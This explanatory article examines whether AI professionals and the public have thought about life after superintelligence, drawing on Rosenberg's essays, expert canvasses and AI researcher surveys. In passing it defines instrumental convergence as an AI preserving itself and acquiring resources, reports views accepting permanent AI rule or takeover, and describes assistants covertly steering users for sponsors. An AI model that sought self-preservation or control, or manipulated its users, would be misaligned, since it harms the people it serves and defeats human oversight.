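# Have researchers and the public considered life after superintelligence?

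## What it would mean to have considered the day after AGI

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg wrote in 2025 that the AI professionals he had asked "have never really considered" what life will be like the day after artificial general intelligence becomes widely available, according to *What happens the day after humanity creates AGI?*, Briefly's digest of his essay. If he is right, the people closest to the technology have thought about when it will arrive and what could go wrong, but hardly at all about how people would live with it.

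### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. Definitions vary, so two people who both say they have thought about life after AGI may have thought about quite different lives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of domains. The blurb for the World Economic Forum's *The day after AGI*, a discussion between two prominent AI figures, sets a higher bar: machines that do "pretty much everything better than humans". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey of AI experts, avoided the term and asked about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as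 well as a typical human". If machines match the typical worker in most professions, there is still paid work for unusually good workers and in the professions machines have not reached. Much less of that work is left if machines do nearly everything better.

A laboratory could also have such a system for some time before it affected anyone's daily life. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. In one survey they cite, AI researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labor was 69 years later than their median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task. Here, "the day after AGI" means the period after such systems become widely available, including the effects on work, institutions, relationships and people's sense of themselves.

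Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for a mind that far outdoes human beings at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that Müller and Bostrom repeat. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. There is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out, so people could argue for years about whether it had arrived.

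One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. Müller and Bostrom describe the extreme case, in which people build a machine of roughly human ability, it creates a more able one, that one does the same, and growth may accelerate into an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the term much more mildly, as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that definition, a coding assistant that saves an engineer an afternoon already contributes a little. Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, where an AI develops its successor with no people involved, has not happened.

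Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Even complete success would not settle whose intentions should count or what those people should want.

### Three questions that people run together

People ask when AGI will come, whether anyone can keep it safe, and how people would live if it came and was safe. Conversations easily move from one of these questions to another, and the last tends to get dropped. Müller and Bostrom's two main questions about the prospect were when to expect it and what impact it would have, "in particular which risks it might entail". They also asked respondents to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". But a respondent could put 60 points on "extremely good" without any notion of what the good would consist of, who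 would receive it, or what people would do all day. Müller and Bostrom kept the questionnaire short to get more replies, and respondents could not have described a society in a question of this form.

A person can have views about when AGI will arrive and whether it will be safe without having considered life afterward. An engineer might expect AGI in 2029 and trust the alignment work completely, but still have no idea who would pay a nurse's pension once hospitals needed few nurses. Someone who doesn't believe AGI is coming can still consider what would follow if it did.

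How people keep AGI safe will partly decide how they live with it, because a system that only three governments may use makes for a different society from one that everybody has at home. Some people also let their answer about safety decide the rest. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company. He thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die. Compared with that, he could accept permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, though it was "not my preferred outcome". An outcome in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI is called a handover. To Teslo, he sounded as though someone else had already settled what humans would be for. His remark shows that someone can hold firm views on the arrival and dangers of superintelligence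 while treating the life that follows as secondary. But it is one remark by an unnamed man, retold by a writer who objects to it, so it isn't evidence of how common the attitude is.

### Four levels of consideration

"Considered" is a loose word. A person who once read a headline about superintelligence has considered it in some sense, and so has a finance minister with a draft law in a drawer. The scale below is this reference's own yardstick, made for comparing very different kinds of evidence:

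1. having heard of the prospect;
2. having an attitude to it, such as hope, fear or indifference;
3. having a worked-out picture of life after it;
4. having a plan.

Nora, a hypothetical bookkeeper for a building firm in a small town, has two children at school. She has heard of superintelligence and fears it, but she has no picture of life after it. She cannot say how the town would raise taxes if most of its employers stopped needing employees, or what her children would be studying for. She has not changed her plans for the mortgage, her pension contributions or the savings for university. If a poll included only questions about whether she had heard of superintelligence and whether it worried her, her answers would make her look like someone who had thought about it a good deal.

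To have a picture, Nora would need to follow at least one chain of consequences through several steps. Suppose the town relies on property tax. House prices depend on what local people earn, so if wages fell, the tax base would shrink a few years later, just when more families needed help. The town would then have to tax something else, perhaps the data centre, or depend on grants from a national government that had found a way to tax the owners of the machines. Nora might be wrong about all of this, but economists would have specific claims to correct, which they don't have now. They could tell her that cheaper goods would offset the lost wages, or that house prices would hold up because land stays scarce.

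A plan adds action, or at least a commitment to act when a stated sign appears. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a guide for individuals, advises readers in their thirties or younger to prefer spending a dollar today to saving it for after 2050. It also advises them to think harder about riding a motorcycle, since advances in medicine might mean that they would lose far more than the usual forty-five years of life in a fatal crash. Each piece of advice rests on a picture of the future. The savings rule assumes that money will matter less later on. Someone who expected wages to collapse while property kept its returns would instead save as much as possible. A plan can therefore be bold even when the picture behind it has little detail, and a reader who copies the plan without the picture can't tell when to drop it.

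Institutions can have plans too. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments set observable triggers in advance. If AI systems start independently completing weeks-long software projects, or automating more than half of AI research, officials should revisit any policy that assumed a long wait.

An expert essay from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, sorts the public differently, by how powerful an AI people imagine. It distinguishes people who do not think about the future of AI at all, a larger number who expect ever more useful chatbots on their phones, and a small group who speculate about AIs that out-think humans and manage the global economy. We can learn little from this about whether people have imagined their own lives alongside such machines. The writer, who claims to belong to the small group, finds that taking such machines seriously makes the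 future of human resilience "unbelievably difficult to fathom". Some people who seem to neglect the subject may simply find it too difficult to imagine.

### Being unprepared and being wrong about dates

A forecaster could correctly predict that AGI will arrive in 2030 and still have no idea what to do about schools when it does. That failure is different from predicting 2045 and being wrong about the date. An essay from the Canadian bank RBC describes this lack of preparation in a scenario where people look back on 2024 as the moment when "we saw the future and blinked".

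People can prepare for AGI before they have a good forecast of it. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with the contingencies that defence planners work on, such as a crisis over Taiwan. Planners may disagree about the odds of such a crisis, but they don't wait to agree before preparing a response. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) similarly calls a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot come in 2027, or if it assumes that it will and has no fallback for a later date.

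All the same, a person who thinks AGI is far off may reasonably do nothing. Preparation costs time and money, and plans go stale. A rough rule makes the choice clearer. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives too soon for anyone to prepare after the first clear signs, *L* the loss that early preparation would avert in that case, and *C* the cost of preparing now. Preparing now is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

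If Nora's town could commission a study of its tax base for $50,000, and the study might save it $2 million of emergency borrowing (both sums are invented), the study pays for itself once *p*, the chance of an early arrival, exceeds 2.5 percent. A councillor who puts that chance at 1 percent can reasonably vote against the study. A person's best guess at the date isn't enough to apply this rule, because someone whose best guess is 2060 may still see a one in ten chance of arrival in the next five years, which would easily justify the study.

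The rule also shows why some preparation can wait longer than the rest. Sarma and colleagues think workforce policy can respond to observed effects on the labor market, such as displacement, whereas safety measures should depend on what the systems can do. That is sensible if displacement is gradual, but less comforting if it happens within a couple of years, because rewriting a tax code or a school curriculum takes about that long. They concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, it could overtake much of the preparation they describe.

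Rosenberg's charge therefore applies more strongly to people who expect AGI soon. A researcher who expects it within three years needs to explain why they have no picture of life after it, while having no picture is consistent for one who doubts that AGI will come this century.

### Late 2026

In November 2026 several measurements and announcements suggested that the time left for such thinking might be short. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI use accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up.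 OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers, that he had developed with Claude. Volunteers certified it by computer the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though the institute that offers a million-dollar prize for a solution had not decided whether to award it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited", but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving", TheWrap reported.

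None of this settles the date. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must largely take the doubling on trust. On 20 November METR published further tests, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The models did badly on the tasks that called for judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's own figures vary widely by task, with 79 percent success at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research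 than the best-known forecasts predicted, and that the gap is widening. Even among researchers who fear an AI takeover, the common view in November was that the extreme risks were a few years away rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). On that timeline, Nora's younger child would still be at school when those risks arrived.

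## What AI professionals say in conversation

In his 2025 Big Think essay, Rosenberg, a virtual-reality pioneer and chief scientist at Unanimous AI, says that for a few weeks he asked AI professionals in his circle whether they were "mentally prepared" for artificial superintelligence. They tended to shrug, then name some worries, such as the job market and AI-powered misinformation. They also hoped superintelligence would cure diseases, revolutionise clean energy, explain the universe or perhaps even bring world peace. He took these answers to mean that they had never really considered the day after it arrives. The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* quoted the essay in June 2025.

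He includes himself in the criticism. He had written about the dangers of superintelligence for well over a decade, but mostly about particular risks, such as AI systems that manipulate people. He had failed to face how his own life would feel when he stood alone in an elevator with a phone that was smarter than he was. He now thinks the resulting identity crisis will affect humanity more than the upheaval in the job market.

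### From the answers to the charge

Laid out in steps, his argument runs like this:

1. He asked AI professionals whether they were mentally prepared for superintelligence.
2. They answered with its effects on the world, good and bad.
3. People who had really considered life after AGI would have talked about what it would do to their sense of who they are.
4. So these people have never really considered it.

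Rosenberg makes an unstated and doubtful assumption about what thoughtful people would have said. Life after AGI includes both a labor market that no longer needs most workers and a world without cancer. An engineer who answers "jobs" may have worked out what would happen to her brother's haulage firm over the following ten years, or she may be repeating a headline. Rosenberg mentions no follow-up questions that could have distinguished the two. On the four-level scale, his contacts had an attitude to superintelligence, and some may also have had a picture.

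When he asked his contacts about their minds, they answered about the world. However carefully they had thought about the world, their answers give some support to a narrower claim, that they had not considered what superintelligence would do to human identity. Strictly, though, the answers show only that nobody brought it up.

Rosenberg's own later writing shows how little anyone can infer from a person not mentioning a subject. In January 2026, researchers asked him what people would need to cope with AI in their decisions, work and daily lives. Rosenberg (2026) wrote about wearable assistants that talk their users into things on behalf of paying sponsors, and he suggested outlawing conversational advertising. He didn't mention an identity crisis, although he had called it the biggest impact on humanity only months before. His contacts may likewise have considered it without mentioning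 it to him.

The sample is also a problem, because Rosenberg doesn't say how many people he asked, where they worked or how many gave each answer. Suppose he had picked 20 AI professionals at random and none had mentioned identity. If a share *q* of the profession would have mentioned it, the chance that none of the 20 would is (1 − *q*)^20, which falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 0.14. Even that result would therefore be compatible with about one in seven AI professionals mentioning identity when asked. Calculations of this kind don't apply to his actual sample, because he asked people he already knew.

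After OpenAI released GPT-5, he made the same charge against the general public. In VentureBeat's *What happens the day after superintelligence*, he invites readers to ask anyone they know whether they are concerned about AI, and predicts that they will hear about jobs, deepfakes and the power of a few large companies. He concludes that most people have never honestly imagined their lives after superintelligence. This version of the charge is weaker, because you would expect people to list concerns when asked for them, and he reports no results from the experiment.

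The computer scientist David Duvenaud reached a similar conclusion after a day of talks about the world after AGI. In Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he wished that the speakers had committed themselves to precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, which would have shown outsiders "just how undeveloped thinking in this area is in general". His judgment counts for more than the shrugs of Rosenberg's contacts, because the people he heard had prepared something to say. But he also suspects that experts speculate too little because speculation looks amateurish, so some of those contacts may have had ideas that they preferred not to share.

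### Would there be an identity crisis?

Rosenberg's prediction could be right even if he is wrong about what his contacts have considered. He expects people to wear AI assistants in glasses, earbuds or pendants, with cameras and microphones that capture everything the wearer sees and hears, and he expects the assistants to offer advice unprompted. In his example, a man walks past a jewellery shop and his assistant reminds him of his twentieth wedding anniversary, then helps him choose a present, because it knows his wife's taste better than he does. His wife will wonder whether he chose the present himself and whether the words he says as he gives it to her are his own. Rosenberg expects that as the advice keeps proving better than wearers' own ideas, they will trust it over their own thoughts and come to feel less consequential.

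This could happen even if nobody misuses the technology. In the VentureBeat version, Rosenberg says he is worried about the best case, where superintelligence is helpful and benevolent. If he is right, aligning AI would not solve the problem, and people who think only about whether AI will be safe would miss it.

To show that people will defer to machines, Rosenberg admits that he once followed his GPS to the end of a dark alley although he could see that something was wrong. The story is a good example of deference, but it doesn't show that deference is demoralising. Millions of people navigate by phone, and few seem to feel diminished by it. Rosenberg would reply that map-reading, unlike reasoning, was never central to anyone's idea of being human. That may be so, but then we can learn little from the GPS example about demoralisation, the part of his forecast that matters most to him.

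Most people also live quite happily near someone cleverer than they are. A junior doctor who shares an elevator with the best surgeon in the hospital isn't the smartest one in it either. But they part ways after the ride, and the surgeon probably can't write songs or negotiate a lease better than everyone else in the building. A superintelligent phone would be better at all of these things, and the doctor would take it home. The comparison makes the crisis less certain but doesn't rule it out.

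Rosenberg's main opponents think such assistants will augment people. In their view, people take credit for what they do with their tools. An architect who uses software for the load calculations still feels that she designed the building, and an assistant that remembered every client and caught every error might make her feel like a more capable version of herself. Rosenberg has reason to take this view seriously, because he has spent his career building technology meant to augment people, starting with augmented reality for the US Air Force.

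Rosenberg's best answer is in his 2026 essay, where he distinguishes a tool from a prosthetic. A tool such as a bicycle amplifies human effort while the rider steers. The AI prosthetic he has in mind also watches its wearer and gives advice that changes what the wearer does next, so it becomes hard to tell who is steering. The disagreement is then about who sets the goals. The assistant has augmented the architect if she decides what the building is for. But if it proposes the building, the client and the sales pitch, and she always agrees because it is always right, her contribution is harder to identify. Rosenberg's proposed rules would limit covert influence and require assistants to disclose their sponsors, but they would not address advice that is honest and better than the wearer's own judgment, which was the danger he had described in Big Think.

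### The Elon University canvass

A few months before the essay appeared, Anderson and Rainie (2025) put nearly the same question to a much larger group. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035*, they asked technology experts how AI would change "the essence of being human" over the following decade. Between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025, the center invited more than 2,000 people from its own database, including technologists, academics, consultants and officials. Invitees could share the survey link with others. In all, 301 people answered at least one question, and 191 of them also answered an open question about the experience of being human in 2035.

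Half of the respondents expected changes for better and worse in about equal measure. Another 23 percent expected change mostly for the worse, 16 percent mostly for the better, and only 6 percent little or no change. On its size, 61 percent chose one of the top two options, "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental, revolutionary" change. The experts also rated twelve human traits one by one. These five bear most closely on Rosenberg's forecast:

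| Trait, by 2035 | More negative change | More positive change | About equal | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% | 16% | 22% | 7% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% | 28% | 8% |
| Individual agency | 44% | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% | 24% | 14% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% | 25% | 3% |

More respondents shared Rosenberg's pessimism about identity than rejected it, though not a majority. Respondents were more worried about people's confidence in their own abilities. Optimists outnumbered pessimists on creativity, although Rosenberg expects machines to make people feel outmatched there.

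These percentages describe only the people who answered. At most about 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who care about the effect of technology on human nature were surely more likely to respond. Few of the named essayists work at the companies building the most capable models, though Vint Cerf of Google does. The center also asked about "advanced AI" in 2035, which one respondent may have read as a better chatbot and another as superintelligence.

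The essays are better evidence of thought than the percentages, because ticking a box takes seconds and the center suggested essays of 500 to 1,000 words. Several contributors made Rosenberg's point before he did. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, wrote that people have long seen themselves as the cleverest beings they know of, and that this self-image "will suffer substantially" once AI tools surpass them. He feared a breakdown of social norms, but added that nobody knows exactly how people will respond. The sociologist Charalambos Tsekeris expected constant comparison with AI to leave some people feeling inadequate or helpless. Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, thought many people are happy partly because the world seems to need them, and that AI would probably end that.

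A few went further and described a way of life. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part I*, the consultant Rabia Yasmeen imagines a 2035 in which assistants handle 75 percent of everyone's daily administration and save each person six hours of digital chores a day. People spend the time on travel, nature and their families, and become more self-aware but also highly dependent on the technology. Her figures imply that people now do eight hours of such chores a day, which seems too high. The AI scientist Eric Saund is more pessimistic. He expects companies to build assistants that become indispensable, people to lose their own competence as a result, and trust in the assistants to turn into obedience. Some people would keep up everyday thinking as a hobby, as people still play chess although computers far outmatch them. He also expects the young to wonder how their ancestors managed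 without AI. That suggests the identity crisis may be limited to adults who remember when humans were the cleverest beings on the planet, because their grandchildren may not feel the loss at all.

Pamela Wisniewski, who studies human-computer interaction at Vanderbilt University, offers a condition that both sides of the augmentation dispute could accept. In her contribution to Anderson and Rainie's report, she argues that AI frees people for more meaningful work if they have already mastered the task they hand over, but deprives them of learning by doing if they haven't.

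Rosenberg wrote in Big Think that "nobody I know is honestly confronting" AI's impact on our identity, a few months after he contributed to a collection of nearly 200 responses on how AI will change the experience of being human. Lee Rainie summed up the collection that spring in Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*. He reported that many of the experts feared it would be "demoralizing," a word Rosenberg also used, for AI to keep surpassing human intelligence. Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit also asked what would be left for our species to do, in an essay in *The Free Press* that Rainie (2025) discussed in May in *The mixed impact AI systems will have*.

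Even so, the canvass and the conversations are compatible. The center told its respondents to imagine people depending on AI and asked how that would affect them, while Rosenberg waited to see whether the subject came up. Many experts may have a lot to say about identity when asked but rarely bring it up themselves. One of the center's respondents, the technology writer John Markoff, agreed with Rosenberg on this, complaining that people had not thought enough about their relationship with the machines they were creating.

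The Imagining the Digital Future Center ran another survey a year later. According to its *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, it invited more than 4,000 experts between December 2025 and February 2026, this time including AI executives, and 386 replied. Of these, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. As for how well most people would adjust, 53 percent expected them to be very or somewhat resilient, and 45 percent expected them to be a little resilient or not at all. The center also asked how many people would manage to keep or rebuild a "sense of self and purpose", which is the closest it came to Rosenberg's question. It didn't publish the answers because, it said, the essays had not addressed that item or the seven others listed with it.

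In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation at the University of Southern Denmark, recommends an identity that doesn't depend on winning: "I am not my output, I am not my speed". He doubts that a dramatic moment of crisis will come. He expects people to let AI write the email, then the report, then the performance review and then the reasons for the decision, until their job consists of clicking "approve" on systems they no longer understand. Work would still get done, and everyone would applaud. If he is right, people would lose just as much as Rosenberg fears but feel fine while it happened, so a survey measuring demoralisation would not detect the loss.

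Two contributors who work on AI safety instead answered the same question about resilience by raising human extinction. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, replied that resilience means nothing if humanity goes extinct. Mikhail Samin, co-founder of the AI Governance and Safety Institute in London, expected AI's effect on people to be that they "stop existing". Both have considered life after superintelligence, and they think humans may not survive to face a crisis of identity.

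### San Francisco, seventeen months later

The conversations Teslo reports from November 2026 went differently from Rosenberg's. The laboratory employee who told her that permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome had plainly thought about what would follow superintelligence. Teslo writes that he said it matter-of-factly. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, but had found that his way of thinking was "not unusual" there and that many people considered handing control to a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. She had also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, though she stresses that most want humanity to survive.

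These people had a picture of who would be in charge. They treated the permanent displacement of human labour almost as a given, and Teslo found hardly any satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another afterwards. Their picture reaches the third level of the scale for government but only the second for ordinary life. Rosenberg's contacts could at least name some things that might happen to a household.

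Rosenberg and Teslo talked to different people, probably asked them different things, and each chose remarks that suited an argument, so their accounts don't show that AI professionals moved from neglect to resignation between 2025 and 2026. Teslo writes "many" without giving a number, and newcomers tend to meet the people who most enjoy explaining a place, who may not be typical of it.

Still, this one conversation is enough to refute the claim that nobody at the AI companies has thought about what comes after superintelligence. The man's remark also expresses a view, that the future is both bad and inevitable, which the Elon researchers' 2025 questionnaire did not offer as an answer. Respondents could call the future better, worse or mixed. Finding out how many of his colleagues share his view would require surveying a defined group of researchers.

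His resignation does help explain why a person might stop at the outline. If someone believes nothing can now change the outcome, he expects preparation to avert no loss. By the earlier rule (*p* × *L* > *C*), no preparation is then worthwhile, however soon he expects superintelligence.

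## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For its 2023 survey, the project collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and reached 18,459 of them by email. It offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the results from 2,778 respondents, 15 percent of the people reached.

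That rate is ordinary for a survey this large, but the results could still be biased. When Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, the biggest difference was that people who worked in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The results therefore describe academics better than they describe company employees like the man Teslo met.

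Müller and Bostrom asked some of the main questions before AI Impacts did, in a 2012 and 2013 survey that they sent to 549 people and that 170 answered. They invited participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2040, and a 75 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. On average, respondents gave a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity. People from the AGI conferences put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 percent, while the most-cited authors put it at 8 percent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for answers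 to find out whether other sceptics had declined, but only three responded.

AI Impacts later reused their question about outcomes almost word for word. In 2023, researchers still rated the world after human-level AI on the five-step scale used a decade earlier.

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming human workers at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which took place after the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, summarizes their answers in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

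### How much thought they had given it

In their 2023 questionnaire, Grace and colleagues asked all respondents a question close to Rosenberg's, about how much thought they had given in the past to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". Only 10.3 percent answered "a great deal". In total, 1,113 people answered "a lot" or "a great deal", and 621 answered "a little" or "very little". If about 2,700 people answered, as for the other question put to everyone, those groups are 41 and 23 percent of the sample, with about 36 percent in between.

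Taken at face value, these answers count against Rosenberg. At most about a quarter of the respondents described themselves in anything like his terms, and even they had usually given the subject some thought. On a parallel question about when such machines would arrive, only 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal". If anything, then, slightly more researchers had thought hard about the social effects than about the date, which is some evidence against the view that the field is obsessed with timelines and ignores what comes after them.

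However, the respondents rated themselves on a four-level scale. A researcher who had spent a weekend reading about deepfakes could honestly choose "a lot" of thought, and so could one who had written a book on how to tax machines. Nobody asked what they had concluded, so a respondent who chose "a lot" may have had a strong attitude but no picture of the future. Grace and colleagues cite the 10.3 percent for a different purpose, as evidence that their survey had not mainly attracted people for whom the future of AI is an ideological cause.

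They also compared the hopes and fears of people who had thought more and less about the subject. The results, from two tables in their appendix, don't fit together:

| | Little or very little thought | A lot or a great deal of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Share who gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
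| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

A median of 15 percent means that at least half of the group answered 15 percent or more, but the first row puts only 41 percent of the same group above 10 percent. The last two rows also conflict. If the median is 5 percent, at most half of the group can have answered more than 5 percent, but one of those rows puts 71 percent above 10 percent.

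The total for the whole sample suggests that the first and third rows are wrong. If 71 percent of the 1,113 and 34 percent of the 621 put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 percent, those two groups alone would account for about 1,000 people. Only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. That would leave fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 who had given the matter a moderate amount of thought, which is hard to believe. Swapping the columns doesn't resolve the discrepancy either. The 71 percent figure may therefore not be reliable evidence that thinking about AI makes researchers pessimistic.

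Separate questions about human extinction showed a smaller difference that is easier to trust. People who had thought more gave a median estimate of 9 percent, and people who had thought less gave 5 percent. Even this difference doesn't show that thinking causes worry, since, as Grace and colleagues note, people may think about a subject because it already worries them.

### Hopes and worries

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought that machines able to outdo people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Yet 58 percent of all respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent. The median probability of an extremely good outcome had fallen from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent.

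AI Impacts gave much more attention to the worst case than to the best. When critics questioned the wording of the worst case, AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that each respondent who finished the survey was asked two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. The median answer was 5 percent for three of the versions and 10 percent for the other. For the best case, the questionnaire gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an "extremely good" outcome, but does not say what flourishing would consist of.

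Grace and colleagues did ask about some features of daily life. They showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation ranked highest, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. The figure was 73 percent both for dangerous groups making powerful tools and for rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 percent for worsening inequality. Respondents were less worried that people would spend less time with one another. 47 percent were seriously concerned that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. The scenario in which automation makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives was the least likely to be called an extreme concern.

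Grace and colleagues warn that a scenario can seem concerning because it would be terrible or because it is likely, and that their results can't separate the two. The results therefore don't show that researchers think meaning hardly matters. The time limit makes the ratings even harder to interpret, because the scenario about meaning depends on near-full automation and respondents had to judge it over the period to 2053. Someone who expected near-full automation in the next century could give the scenario a low rating and still think it would be a disaster. Even so, more than 30 percent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, so the worry that Rosenberg did not find among his contacts was fairly common among researchers who were shown it on a list.

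Researchers asked to name their own worries sound more like the people he talked to. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which 11 percent mentioned malicious use, 10 percent misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs. Only 3 percent mentioned existential risk, though more were worried about controlling advanced AI. The questions were open-ended, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an article on a little-known website.

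In one survey, 9 percent of researchers raised misinformation themselves, while in another, 86 percent called it a serious concern when they saw it on a list. The researchers and questions differed, so the figures aren't precisely comparable. But the pattern is the same as in the Elon canvass, where experts had plenty to say about identity once they were asked. Rosenberg's anecdote about how AI professionals talk is also more credible because the worries he heard, jobs and misinformation, are among those that researchers most often raise themselves.

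Many AI experts are unfamiliar with basic arguments about technical risk, so we can't assume that researchers neglect social life after superintelligence because they are busy with that risk. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety. Intelligibberish reports that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an advanced AI with almost any goal would also try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with most goals. Field found that the experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent and took existential risk far more seriously.

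A sample of 111 is small, and some of the experts may have known the argument without knowing its name. Someone could also have a detailed picture of life after AGI without having heard of instrumental convergence. Still, if the figure is roughly right, most AI experts have not studied the technical dangers very closely either, and the specialised minority who have may be unusually visible in public debate.

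### The sixty-nine-year gap

The 2023 survey asked about the arrival of human-level machines in two ways. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor arrives when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. Under both definitions, respondents were to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

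Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50 percent. That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor.

A job consists of tasks, or is itself one big task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. Machines should therefore reach the point of doing every job no later than they reach the point of doing every task, or at most shortly afterwards. Yet the group asked about tasks gave an even chance by 2047, while the group asked about jobs gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and an even chance only by 2116.

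A child who is eight in 2026 will be 29 in 2047, with most of her working life ahead of her, and would be 98 in 2116. Parents deciding whether to save for her training as an accountant would get opposite advice from AI researchers, depending on which question the researchers had been asked.

This gap looks like good evidence that respondents hadn't examined their answers. Anyone who had thought through a world where machines can do everything would surely notice that "everything" includes jobs. Someone who hadn't would have to make up a date on the spot, so the wording of the question would matter a great deal. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Other small changes to the questions moved the dates too. HLMI came out 17 years away when Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities.

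One reply is that people may reasonably think of a job as more than the sum of its tasks. A head nurse checks dosages and writes rotas, but she also notices when a colleague is about to resign and takes the blame when something goes wrong. Researchers may think of items a laboratory could test one at a time when they hear "every task", but of a whole person at work when they hear "every occupation".

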